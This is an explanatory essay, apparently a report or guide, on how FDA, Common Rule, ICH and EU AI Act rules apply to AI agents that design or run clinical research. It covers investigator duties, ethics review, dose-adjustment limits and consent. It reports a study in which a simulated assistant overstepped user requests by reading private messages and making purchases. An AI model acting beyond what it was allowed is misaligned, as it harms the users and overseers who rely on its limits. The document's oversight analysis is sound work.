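The FDA's device rules define a subject to include a person "on whose specimen" an investigator uses the device. A woman whose leftover blood is run through an experimental analyser is therefore a subject, even if nobody at the laboratory knows who she is. The definition covers her because the FDA is concerned with whether a product works, and a cancer test that misses tumours is just as dangerous if the laboratory never learned the patients' names.

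NIH extends this reasoning from blood to data. It requires ethics review for AI that analyses human data to find people who may develop a disease, even if all the data are de-identified and the model is still being trained. A company could contest that reading, because the regulation covers specimens and does not mention data. A cautious overseer will follow NIH, since asking a committee is far less trouble than discovering after the study that it needed approval.

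Agents also make the Common Rule's approach to identifiability less reliable. One of its exemptions covers existing records if the investigator stores the information so that she can't readily work out who the people are. How readily she can do that depends on her tools. An agent that can search the web and combine databases might match a rare diagnosis, an age and a small town to a name in minutes. In 2022, before such agents were common, SACHRP called a re-examination of identifiability overdue and judged much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data.

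### The investigator has to be a person

Every trial under the drug rules needs an investigator, whom the regulation defines as "an individual who actually conducts a clinical investigation". When a team conducts the trial, the investigator is its responsible leader, and the other investigators on the team must also be individuals. A sponsor, by contrast, is a "person", which in these rules can mean a company, a university or a government agency. Software is neither an individual nor a legal entity, so it can't fill either role, and a drug trial with no human investigator is illegal.

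A clinical investigator's duties would make little sense for software. The investigator gives the sponsor a record of her training and experience and confirms that she has read about and understands the drug's risks. She promises to "personally conduct or supervise" the study and to make sure that everyone who assists her knows their obligations. She may give the drug only to participants under her supervision or that of a subinvestigator who answers to her. If she breaks the rules repeatedly or deliberately, the FDA can bar her from testing products it regulates.

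But the regulation sets no limit on how many patients or decisions one investigator may "supervise". A company could name one physician as the investigator for an agent that treats 5,000 people in ten states, and point to her signature if anyone asked who was in charge. A signature alone would not satisfy the definition of an investigator, which requires that participants receive the drug under her "immediate direction". An overseer can test this by asking what she would have to do to stop one patient's dose tonight. If she would have to email the software company and wait until morning, she has little immediate control over the treatment.

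The penalty also fits agents badly. It depends on repetition because an investigator who keeps enrolling unsuitable patients is a danger, while one who does it once has made a mistake. But an agent with one wrong setting can quickly repeat the same breach 300 times, and the regulation does not specify whether that counts as one failure or 300.

### Handing a task to an agent

ICH E6(R3), the current Good Clinical Practice standard, allows investigators to delegate trial activities to other persons or parties, but investigators keep ultimate responsibility. They must make sure those they delegate to are qualified, supervise them in proportion to the risk, and keep a record of who does the significant tasks. Overall responsibility for participants' medical care stays with a qualified physician or, where appropriate, a dentist or another health professional permitted by local rules.

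Computerised systems come under different provisions. Their users need training, and the responsible party has to validate the system for its purpose. The system must also have access controls, a record of changes to the data, and checks on updates before anyone relies on them. The sponsor and investigator should also document which of them is responsible for what.

An investigator who has an agent screen patients is therefore using a tool, not delegating the task as she would to a nurse. Either she or the qualified person she has put in charge of the agent is responsible for the result. The delegation record should name that person, and the systems documentation should list the agent, its version and the evidence that it works. A sponsor that shows only that the software passed a test still has to show that a competent person is overseeing it.

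AI agents are harder to validate than older software, which normally gives the same output for the same input. When Wehr and colleagues reran one of their studies five times, the analyses differed considerably. Because a few successful runs prove little about an agent's reliability, the sponsor needs to measure error rates over many realistic cases and measure them again when the model changes.

Supervision can also be weaker than it feels to the supervisor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds oversaw a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. A second group, which set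 rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, blocked only about 40% but felt no less in control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they should have stopped when the assistant asked.

The participants were members of the public who spent about 11 minutes on a pretend trip to the airport, and an investigator with a patient's life at stake may be more careful. Yan also added participants to the second group after random assignment had ended, though the result held without them. The experiment still gives an overseer reason to be skeptical when a sponsor says the agent always asks the investigator first, and to look instead at how often the investigator refuses.

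### When an agent enrols an ineligible patient

Suppose a trial excludes anyone with poor kidney function. An AI agent screening a 70-year-old man finds his normal test result from January but misses an abnormal one from June, because it came from a different laboratory that uses another format. The agent enrols him, the drug builds up in his blood, and he goes into hospital.

The investigator answers to the FDA first. She is responsible for following the protocol and protecting the people in her care, and it is no defence that the software chose a participant. But she is in a much better position if she checked the agent's selections against the laboratory reports than if she approved forty names in a minute.

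The sponsor has to choose qualified investigators, monitor the trial and act when it discovers a breach. Under part 312, it must promptly get the investigator to comply or end her participation. That remedy suits cases where the investigator is the source of the problem. If the problem is a fault in an AI agent that the sponsor chose and installed at 40 hospitals, removing one investigator leaves the fault in place at the other 39. The sponsor's duty to monitor the trial then has to include searching every site for patients with a missed result.

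The software supplier may have no duties under part 312 unless the sponsor transfers some of its obligations to the supplier, in writing, as a contract research organisation. The sponsor keeps any obligation that the document does not transfer. If the agent is an investigational device, whoever sponsors the study of it, often the supplier, also has duties under the device rules. Otherwise, the supplier's responsibilities come mainly from its contract and the general law on defective products and negligence.

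The hospital may be liable as the investigator's employer, or because its own staff failed to connect the second laboratory's results. If the research has HHS funding, the hospital has given the government a written assurance that it will follow the Common Rule. According to ACRP's glossary, the international standard allows for regions where the institution also has the investigator's duties.

The FDA's rules determine who answers to the regulator, but not who pays the man's hospital bill. Compensation depends mostly on state law, contracts and insurance, and several parties may share the blame. Each can argue that another was at fault: the supplier had warned about unusual formats, the sponsor had told sites to check, and the investigator had never seen the warning. Responsibilities are much easier to divide before the trial. The ethics committee can ask for a page that names who verifies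 eligibility, who investigates the agent's errors, who can switch it off, and whose insurance covers an injury.

### The European Union

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation covers clinical trials of medicines, whoever funds them. The investigator must be an individual who is a doctor or belongs to another profession that the country accepts for the role. An AI agent running a drug trial in Lyon therefore needs a human investigator, as one in Boston does. A sponsor can contract out any of its tasks but remains responsible for them. Member states must ensure that arrangements exist to compensate injured participants, which American federal rules do not require.

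The EU's AI Act adds a second set of legal rules. It does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system. They distinguish three roles, which in a trial could easily fall to three different companies: the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the deployer that uses the agent. They also advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is close to the list of decisions that an overseer needs anyway.

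Article 2 of the EU AI Act has two exemptions for research, and both are narrower than they look. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's intent, other AI remains subject to the Act when researchers use it. A dosing algorithm that a university wrote for a single trial probably qualifies for the exemption, but a commercial agent that also runs hospital appointments doesn't. The exemption is harder to apply to an agent that a company built on a general-purpose model for use in trials, because lawyers can disagree about whether the "system" was developed for research or merely adapted to it.

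The other exemption covers research, testing and development before an AI product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 govern such tests for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including software that triages emergency patients. The provider needs a plan approved by the national authority, the informed consent of the people involved, and qualified people to oversee the test. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, a condition that an agent that sends out tablets could hardly meet.

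Most dosing agents would not come under Article 60 of the AI Act. They are more likely to be medical devices, so the EU's device regulations would govern clinical studies of them. The AI Act's research exemptions do not override device law or the Clinical Trials Regulation, so a sponsor that relies on an exemption still has to comply with those laws.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 2 has applied since February 2025 and Articles 60 and 61 since August 2, 2026. The dates for the main duties on high-risk systems are less settled, because the European Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025. An overseer should check those dates in the current consolidated text. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. They concluded that a high-risk agent whose behaviour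 drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

Compensation may become easier to obtain. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. The man with the missed kidney result would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that its maker was careless.

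### Studies that fall outside the rules

The largest gap in US federal protection is privately funded research that tests neither a drug nor a device. For example, a start-up could have an AI agent try different fasting schedules on 5,000 healthy volunteers through their phones. The Common Rule doesn't apply without federal money, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease is not a medical device. The agent could lengthen the fasts each week until people began to drop out, and no federal rule would require an ethics committee to review the plan. Privately funded studies of new surgical techniques can also fall outside these rules if they use only ordinary instruments.

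An early government draft of the revised Common Rule would have covered some clinical trials without federal funding. The final version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), does not cover them. CITI Program, a company that trains researchers, lists the idea among the abandoned proposals in its *Overview of the Final Rule Revisions*.

Yan's experiment on permissions is a low-risk example of this gap. The study had independent funding and tested no medical product, so neither set of American rules appears to have applied. Yan reports having no access to an institutional ethics board, and no one reviewed the study or formally found it exempt. Commercial boards review studies for a fee, but a researcher without an institution would have to find the money. The participants gave informed consent and received $10, and the assistant never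 touched a real account, so a committee would almost certainly have allowed the study. But even if the assistant had controlled people's meals for a month, the law would not have required anyone other than the researcher to assess the risk.

Quality improvement is another gap in the rules. If a hospital has an agent vary the timing of discharge calls to cut its own readmissions, it is arguably improving its service rather than seeking general knowledge. Treating the project as quality improvement is reasonable when the alternatives are both ordinary care. It becomes a loophole if the agent randomises patients, withholds a follow-up that some of them need, and produces a result that the supplier uses to sell the agent elsewhere. The overseer should ask how the organisers plan to use the result, and ask again when the plan changes.

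Companies also test products on their users. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts changed what users wrote. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its ethics committee did not need to review it, because Facebook had collected the data. The device rules similarly exempt consumer preference testing if it is not meant to determine safety or effectiveness and puts nobody at risk. If an AI agent tries a hundred versions of a conversation with lonely users and keeps whichever version holds their attention longest, its maker might consider this preference testing, while most other people might consider it a psychological experiment.

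Self-experiments are the hardest to classify. Few people would want a committee to supervise someone who asks a chatbot to plan a month of caffeine doses and keeps a diary. But if a company's agent plans the same experiment for 10,000 subscribers, assigns them different doses and pools the diaries, the company is running a trial, even though each subscriber believes the experiment is her own. If the agent assigns different doses of an approved medicine, part 312 could well apply, and the company would be a sponsor that had failed to appoint an investigator. If it assigns diets or breathing exercises, the company would probably have to meet only the requirements of consumer law and its own terms of service.

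### Whether to extend the rules

HHS terminated SACHRP, the body best placed to advise on these gaps, effective March 31, 2025. Bourque and Hesse (2025) recount in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* that SACHRP's expert volunteers had advised the government since 2003, on subjects that included research with children and trials outside hospitals. SACHRP's AI recommendations are still online, but they date from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, and deal mainly with data. The federal office that enforces the Common Rule remains, although the advocacy group Public Citizen describes its enforcement as rare.

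The Common Rule may become looser. Two pseudonymous writers for an activist newsletter, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), report in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* that HHS plans more exceptions to ethics review and lower standards for consent. They openly oppose the plan, and they link to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda, which announces intentions but does not change anyone's duties. A study that starts now must meet the current rules, and its overseer should check for a published proposal before assuming that those rules will last until the study ends.

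One argument for a wider law is that participants face the same risk whoever funds the study. The limits of the older rules were tolerable partly because dangerous research needed hospitals, staff and usually either a federal grant or a product that required FDA approval, so most of it came under some rule. AI agents remove much of that need. Explore Science's agents, for example, did most of the work on a study for little money. If a person with a credit card can recruit several hundred people, a rule tied to federal money will miss more of the research each year. SACHRP also warned that if the matter were left to individual institutions, some people would have much better protection than others.

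Opponents can point out that ethics review takes time and money and that most of the newly covered studies would resemble Yan's. Committees already review plenty of harmless surveys, and thousands more would leave less time for the dosing trials that need it. A broad definition would also cover every shop that compares two web pages. Wider coverage wouldn't fix the problem that most troubled SACHRP, harm to groups, such as when an algorithm works badly for a minority. Most committees read the Common Rule as forbidding them to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they would set that harm aside in the additional studies too.

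Cost is a strong objection to covering every study, but a much weaker one to a rule that depends on what happens to participants. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal protections, whoever funds it, and research in the state has continued. A narrower federal rule could cover any study in which software, without a person deciding each case, changes what people swallow, how long they sleep or fast, or what treatment they receive. It would not cover surveys or simulated shopping trips. It would also miss some dangerous studies, particularly psychological ones, where the harm is harder to foresee than an overdose.

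## Reviewing the protocol before anyone is enrolled

Once it is clear which rules apply, an ethics committee has to decide whether the study may begin. According to HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it first has to find that:

- the researchers have minimised the risks by using a sound design and, where appropriate, procedures that participants would undergo anyway;
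- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of participants is equitable;
- the researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless the rule allows a waiver;
- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe;
- where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and confidentiality.

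The FDA's rules contain nearly the same list. None of these criteria depends on who wrote the protocol or who will carry it out, so a committee can apply them to an AI-directed study without new law, though it needs different evidence to do so.

### Evidence for each criterion

When an AI system has drafted the protocol, the committee should ask where every number that affects participants came from, including the starting dose, the sample size and the number of blood draws. A language model learns from thousands of earlier protocols, so its draft may include a monthly scan only because similar trials had one. Even if the model explains its choices, the investigator should still mark which procedures belong to ordinary care and justify the rest, and a statistician who did not work on the draft should recalculate the sample size.

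If an agent will run the study, the sponsor also has to show how often it makes dangerous mistakes. Suppose the agent will adjust doses 12 times for each of 60 people, or 720 times in all, and the sponsor reports no dangerous errors in 300 realistic test cases. By a standard rule of thumb, an error that has not occurred in *n* independent tests could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which here is 1 in 100. At that rate, the agent would make about seven dangerous errors during the trial. To lower that number to one, the sponsor would need about 2,160 test cases with no dangerous errors. The calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the real patients.

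When the committee weighs risk against benefit, it counts only what the research adds, not the risks of treatment that participants would have had anyway. For a dosing agent, the added risk is the difference in risk between letting the agent set doses and having a doctor adjust the same drug at ordinary appointments. The sponsor can estimate this before enrolment by running the agent alongside ordinary care without anyone acting on the doses it recommends. For an AI-written protocol, someone should look up the studies behind the claimed benefits, because a model can cite papers that don't exist or that found something else. The committee also has less evidence than before that the research question is important, because when a team spent six months writing a protocol, the effort was at least some evidence that somebody thought the answer mattered.

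To check that selection is fair, the committee should look at the people the software leaves out. Suppose a recruiting agent reads 5,000 medical records and proposes 200 patients. A nurse could check a random 100 of the other 4,800 files by hand. If five of those patients were eligible, the agent probably missed about 240 in total, more than the 200 it proposed. The sponsor should also report the age, sex, ethnicity and first language of the people the agent passed over. A study that people can join only by smartphone excludes those without one before any software reads a record. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a review tool by a task force from hospitals, universities, drug companies and AI laboratories, has reviewers ask whether the researchers will provide devices and internet access.

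The committee reviews the consent process as well as the consent form, and the Common Rule lets it observe that process or send someone to observe it. If a chatbot will answer volunteers' questions, committee members can test it first by posing as volunteers who read poorly or who believe the trial is their last hope.

A monitoring plan should be specific enough for someone to follow at night. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) say the plan should state what the researchers will measure, how often, who acts on the results, and which results lead that person to change, suspend or end the study.

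Privacy depends partly on where the software runs. In the briefing *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026), a radiology professor who has reviewed studies for Emory University's ethics committee since 2016, advises researchers to state who operates the computers and what participant information reaches them. A chatbot's web page looks the same whether the hospital or an outside company runs the model behind it. Researchers should also say whether the model only reads participants' records or trains on them, because a trained model may retain and later reveal what it read.

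### Tools written mainly for AI as the thing tested

Committees can take some of these questions from a framework that the MRCT Center developed with WCG, a company that runs ethics committees, and published in June 2025. Reviewers first establish that a project is research with human participants, then sort it by how it uses AI. If the AI is the intervention, they work through detailed questions about validation, bias, human control and whether the software keeps learning. If the AI helps with the "administration of research", they use a short checklist at the end of the framework.

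In the framework, administration includes recruiting participants, drafting protocols and answering participants' questions, and these uses could fall outside the committee's remit. That is sensible for software that transcribes interviews, but it is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule for a recruiting agent, because the committee has to find that selection is equitable whoever or whatever does the selecting. An agent that sets doses gets the fuller review, because the framework's definition of AI in research includes systems that directly influence the intervention. A committee should ask the sponsor of any AI-directed study two questions that appear even in the short checklist: who is accountable for the AI, and can a person review and override its actions in time?

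The University of Washington's August 2025 guidance covers AI as experimenter more fully. It applies to research led by the university's medical school that enrols the university's patients or uses their data, and it expressly includes AI for recruitment, safety monitoring and analysis. Researchers complete an extra form on AI, and the committee checks the answers against the approval criteria. The guidance exempts administrative tools that the health system has already approved for clinical or business use, as long as researchers use them for the approved purpose. An appointment assistant could qualify, but if it began deciding which participants to see sooner, it would exceed that purpose, and the committee might not hear about it.

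The guidance owes much of its structure to a model that Eto and colleagues have developed since 2024, which ties the depth of review to how close the AI comes to affecting anyone:

1. Researchers train the system on existing data.
2. People examine its outputs, but nobody acts on them.
3. The outputs influence real decisions. The committee now requires a way to override the system, disclosure to participants, continuing monitoring, and a plan for switching the system off when the study ends or stops early.

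Before the first stage, researchers write down what the system is for, whom it serves, where it will operate, and which decisions no one may base on its output. Washington's committee reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must apply again or submit a modification before starting the next.

This staged approach suits a dosing algorithm that a university builds from scratch. It works less well for a sponsor that rents a general-purpose model and wants it to start recruiting patients next month. An AI company carried out the first stage where the committee couldn't see it, and the sponsor may be tempted to skip the second. The committee should still insist on the second stage, a silent test that shows how the system behaves with this hospital's patients. A system that drafts protocols is even harder to fit into these stages, because people sign everything it writes, yet its choices affect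 every participant.

At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the staged model, and Eto and colleagues report that reviewers feel more confident using it. This evidence does not show that the model changes reviews or better protects participants. Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier set of AI questions, piloted in the Veterans Affairs health system, because its evaluation recorded reviewers' attitudes but showed neither of these effects.

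Huang's briefing, which is a personal view and not Emory policy, offers the best test of when a committee needs help with an AI experimenter. Huang recommends expert review when AI can take autonomous actions, or enter clinical systems, in ways that could affect participants or bypass human oversight. The test depends on what the software can do, so it would cover a recruiting agent that might count as administration under the MRCT framework. But none of Huang's four examples runs a study. One is a program that outlines brain tumours, one is a chatbot that advises on cancer, and two are systems that predict disease.

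The Common Rule requires a committee to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone unaffiliated with the institution. None of them has to understand software, so outside experts matter. The committee can invite specialists to advise, but they cannot vote. It should choose someone who does not work for the supplier, which can be hard in a small field.

### What fourteen experts agreed on

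The panel in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* also treated AI as the thing being tested, in this case software that screens young people for diabetic eye disease. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the answers and respond again. They invited 24 people, and 14 agreed, all based in the United States. Twelve answered the open questions in the first survey, ten rated statements in the second, and 13 contributed to a final meeting. Nine statements won strong agreement, two won moderate agreement, and four divided the panel. Strong agreement meant at least 80% of those rating, which could be as few as eight people.

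Several of the nine statements are useful to a committee. The panel agreed that researchers should describe both the people in the study and the people the software is meant for, discuss how its error rates are set for minority and majority groups, and tell participants about other uses of their data. The panel was divided on four statements, including one that AI differs from other interventions because its results may not transfer to other places and populations. Any protocol of this kind should include one of the final recommendations, that researchers define in advance how large a gap in performance between groups would make them modify the software, monitor it more closely or not use it.

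The first survey also raised the question of what researchers owe a child who screens positive. One panellist wondered whether the team could simply observe how many families went on to see an ophthalmologist, or had to make the appointments for them. A committee will face the same question whenever an AI agent notices something wrong with a participant, and the protocol should specify who acts on it.

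The panel's agreement barely covers AI as the experimenter. None of its nine statements concerns software that changes during a study, chooses the participants or decides what happens to them next.

### When the system changes after approval

Under the HHS text, investigators must not change an approved study without the committee's approval, unless they need to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. This rule works well when changes are rare and a person decides to make each one, but an adaptive system changes as part of its normal operation, and its supplier can alter it overnight without telling the hospital.

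One solution is to freeze the software. Huang offers sample wording for a study that uses a model to predict Alzheimer's disease, in which the researchers lock the model version, its trained weights and the prompt template before the analysis, and the model does not learn from new study data. For an agent, researchers should also freeze its tools and the databases it consults, since changing either can change what the agent does. Freezing ensures that the safety tests still apply to the software in use and lets the researchers report exactly what they tested.

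Freezing the software also preserves any faults. A supplier may withdraw a version halfway through a three-year trial, so the sponsor needs a contract that keeps it available or a copy it can run itself. Frozen software can still start to perform worse. If the hospital changes laboratories, the model may receive results in a form it handles badly, an example of what the MRCT framework calls a data shift.

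The committee could instead require an amendment for every change. This is appropriate for a new model or a new group of patients. Approval of minor changes can be quick, because the chair or an experienced member can approve them without a meeting, though only the full committee can reject them. But an agent that reviews 60 people's doses every two weeks could generate 60 requests each time. A reviewer would soon approve requests without reading them, and patients would wait for doses they needed.

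A committee can also approve a range of adaptation, as it does for adaptive randomisation. Any dose within that range is then part of the approved protocol. This lets the treatment adjust to the patient, but the committee has to judge decisions before they are made. Under the MRCT framework, it would ask what limits the adaptation, which results trigger another review, and whether the sponsor can go back to an earlier version. Most studies of this kind will need a frozen model, an approved range for its routine decisions, and amendments for everything else.

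### A dose-adjusting agent

Imagine a 26-week trial in which an agent adjusts a blood pressure drug for 60 adults. Doctors normally prescribe 10 to 40 mg a day, and everyone starts on 10 mg. Every two weeks from week 2 to week 24, the agent reads the results from each participant's home monitor. It may raise the dose by 10 mg, lower it by 10 mg or leave it alone, and it must stay between 10 and 40 mg. The committee might sort possible changes like this:

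| Change | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Move one person's dose by 10 mg at a scheduled review, within the limits | Allowed | The committee has approved these choices, and the agent logs the readings it used |
| Leave the dose alone because readings are missing | Allowed | Missing data never justify an increase |
| Withhold the drug, or cut it by more than 10 mg, after a faint or a very low reading | Allowed with notice | The investigator hears at once and the committee within five working days |
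| Re-estimate how people respond to the drug, by the method in the protocol | Allowed with notice | The updated agent must first pass the original safety tests |
| Install a security fix | Allowed with notice | Recommendations on the test cases stay the same, and the sponsor can restore the old version |
| Replace the model, rewrite its instructions or give it a new tool | New review needed | The earlier tests no longer describe the software in use |
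| Exceed 40 mg, move by 20 mg at a time or review doses weekly | New review needed | The committee has not weighed these risks |
| Admit people with kidney disease | New review needed | The drug may build up in their blood |
| Vary doses to learn about something other than blood pressure | New review needed | This is a different study, even if every dose is within the limits |

These limits are narrow, yet they allow about 75,000 dose sequences for a single participant. The committee can't inspect them all, so it should look at the most extreme ones. In the fastest increase, a participant goes from 10 mg to 40 mg by week 6 and stays there. If the members would object to a doctor giving all 60 participants that sequence, the range is too wide. The limits also permit a dose that goes up and down every two weeks for six months, so the committee may want to cap the number of changes.

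The category of changes that need only notice has a precedent in the FDA's device rules, which let a sponsor make certain small changes to an experimental device during a study, in response to what it has learned, and notify the agency within five working days. A committee should be careful about which changes it puts in this category. Even lowering a dose can be dangerous, since suddenly reducing an epilepsy drug can cause seizures.

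Someone also has to make sure that the agent stays within the range. The sponsor can build the limits into the dispensing system, so that it rejects an order from the agent for 50 mg. Checking whether the agent's software has changed is harder. The Common Rule requires committees to decide which studies need someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing material has changed. If the hospital runs the model, its computing staff can compare the installed version with the approved one. If a supplier runs it, the staff can repeat the test cases every week and look for different answers, which will catch large changes but may miss small ones. Committees must normally review such trials again at least once a year, but they can do so sooner. For a trial that uses an agent, the first of these reviews could come after ten participants.

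### Whether review costs more lives than it saves

This scrutiny takes time, and critics think ethics review already takes too much. A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that when someone dies in a badly run trial, the victim is known and the family can sue, but deaths among people waiting for a treatment that review has delayed go unnoticed. It cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments that reported in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. An analysis of 52 studies also found that committees varied widely in how long they took and what they decided, even for identical protocols.

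The ISIS-2 estimate relies on hindsight, because the trial's treatments turned out to work. Delaying a trial of a harmful new drug may spare its participants, and a fair estimate would subtract any lives saved this way. Faster approval also would not have helped Jesse Gelsinger, whose death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 the institute itself recounts. The lead investigator had a large financial interest in a company that stood to gain, most of the people overseeing the trial worked for the university, and repeated departures from the protocol went uncorrected.

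The critics have a stronger case about delays that have nothing to do with ethics. The institute describes one study, of stored samples from people with a rare disease, that waited two and a half years for approval. The first six months passed before a writer employed by the university had drafted the application. In a trial comparing flu vaccines, hospitals that accepted a central committee's review got approval in 81 days on average, without anyone relaxing the criteria, compared with 121 days for the others.

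The institute wants investigators to be free to choose among qualified committees, including independent ones that charge a fee. Independent committees handled 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Although these committees have no university to protect, they have paying customers, and a sponsor with a risky protocol may prefer the committee that asks the fewest questions.

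AI strengthens the case for both faster review and careful review. An 81-day wait would last more than 100 times as long as the processing for one of Explore Science's projects. But an agent that can design a study in a day can also expose hundreds of people to a bad one before anybody notices. The time a protocol spends in a queue is the delay worth removing. An approved range also helps with this, because one careful review replaces hundreds of small ones.

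### Using AI to help the committee

Some ethicists want to shorten the queue for review by giving committees AI tools. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that supporters expect language models to find errors and omissions so that members can concentrate on harder questions, while critics fear that reviewers will rely on the models too much. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects further proposals, such as using AI to compare a protocol with the regulations or with the committee's past decisions. Comparison with past decisions would make a committee more consistent, but it would also lead the committee to repeat its mistakes.

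Most of the measured results concern clerical work. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models extract information from Japanese research documents, running each task ten times. GPT-4o summarised the aims and background accurately in 80% of runs and the older GPT-4 in 30%, and both were right every time about the study design and the risks and benefits. GPT-4o listed the same two benefits for participants in every run when given precise instructions, but between three and eight when given general ones, sometimes including compensation for health risks and the protection of personal information. Neither is a reason to accept a risk, so a committee that relied on a list that included them would have overestimated what participants stood to gain. A single assessor scored the results, and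 nobody compared them with a human committee's review.

Two other tests resemble a committee's routine checks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI systems on 32 standard queries about the information sheets of six clinical trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* used GPT-4.1 to determine from consent forms what later researchers could do with the data, and the model was right about 80% of the time. Newer models would probably do better on all these tasks. But finding a risk in a document is much easier than deciding whether the risk is worth taking, and Fukataki and colleagues left that kind of judgment for later research.

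Software can't take a committee member's place, because the Common Rule requires a list of members by name, with their degrees and experience, and approval takes a majority of the members present at a meeting. If the same language model drafted the protocol and checks it for the committee, it may miss the same problems both times. A committee should therefore ask which model the sponsor used and choose a different one. It can also test a tool before relying on it by running it on 50 old protocols, including some that members sent back with serious objections, and counting how many of those objections the tool missed.

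## Obtaining consent to a study that can change itself

Even after an ethics committee approves a study, each person still has to agree to take part. Their consent is valid only if they have the capacity to decide, receive the information that matters, understand it, choose freely and can leave later without penalty. Valid consent is harder to obtain for a study that adapts as it runs, because nobody can tell participants exactly what will happen to them when they sign up.

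In the United States, section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists what researchers must tell each participant under the Common Rule:

- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what it involves and which procedures are experimental;
- the foreseeable risks, and any benefits to her or to others;
- other treatments that might be better for her;
- how far her records will stay confidential;
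- whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, if the study carries more than minimal risk;
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
- that she may refuse, or stop at any time, without losing anything she is entitled to;
- whether researchers may reuse her data or samples in later studies after removing identifying details.

Some further items apply "when appropriate", and at least four of them will nearly always be appropriate in an AI-directed drug trial. Researchers should warn participants that there may be unforeseeable risks, explain when the investigator might end their participation, describe how to leave the trial safely, and promise to tell them about significant new findings. The section does not mention AI. It makes the investigator responsible for obtaining consent and guarantees a chance to discuss the study, but it doesn't require that discussion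 to be with a person.

### What to tell participants about the AI

Researchers often leave the AI out of the consent form. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent documents of 114 trials involving AI on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025. In 66 of them (58%), the researchers did not disclose the type of AI or its use. Only 34 of the registry entries lacked this information, so in at least 32 trials the researchers gave it to the registry but left it out of the form. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks.

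Only 16 forms (14%) were both short enough to read in ten minutes and easier than first-year college reading. By the formula Su and colleagues used, a text reaches that level when its sentences average about three words of three or more syllables. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. The sample is a limited guide to AI-directed studies because Su and colleagues rated only three of the 114 trials as high risk. They also could not tell what staff explained aloud or what participants understood.

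Their remedy is a checklist of 15 requirements, beginning with the AI's type, role and level of autonomy. Of these three, the type matters least to most patients, because a woman who reads "machine learning" still doesn't know whether a doctor will see her dose before she swallows it. Fifteen requirements may also be hard to fit within a ten-minute limit, and the four experts who rated the checklist gave its readability requirements the lowest marks.

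A sensible way to choose what to disclose is to ask what would affect someone's decision to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of ordinary care, recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their treatment or talks to them directly, but not getting a separate signature for every background program. In a study, the overseer's list of decisions covers most of what participants need to be told. If software sets doses, decides who is eligible or sorts messages about symptoms, participants should know that and who can overrule it. In a US survey cited by Su and colleagues, more than 80% of people wanted to know whenever AI was used in their care, so even software that books appointments probably deserves a mention, though no more than a line.

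Participants should know before they type anything that they will be chatting with an AI system. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2026. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which describes software for online experiments, offers sample wording and warns that every message goes to the model's provider as well as the researchers' database. Participants may not expect this when they tell a friendly chatbot about something private, such as their drinking.

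### Describing a protocol that may adapt

No consent form could list every sequence of doses that the agent in the imaginary blood pressure trial might choose. Researchers can instead describe the approved limits on how often and by how much the dose may change, and on how high it can go. They should also say that the steepest allowed increase would quadruple the dose by week 6, because few people would guess this from the statement "A computer program may adjust your dose," even though it is true.

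Participants also need to know why the agent adjusts the dose. Even within the same limits, an agent that tries to lower blood pressure as far as it safely can will choose different doses from one that tries to learn how people respond. If some changes serve the research more than the participants, researchers have to tell them.

Under the Common Rule, a sponsor can't avoid all this by asking people to agree in advance to whatever the system later studies. The rule recognises "broad consent" to unspecified future research only for storing and reusing identifiable data and samples, not for new experiments on the person. The participants in a sleeping drug trial could therefore agree in advance to later analyses of their sleep records, but not to any new doses an agent later selects.

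### When to ask again

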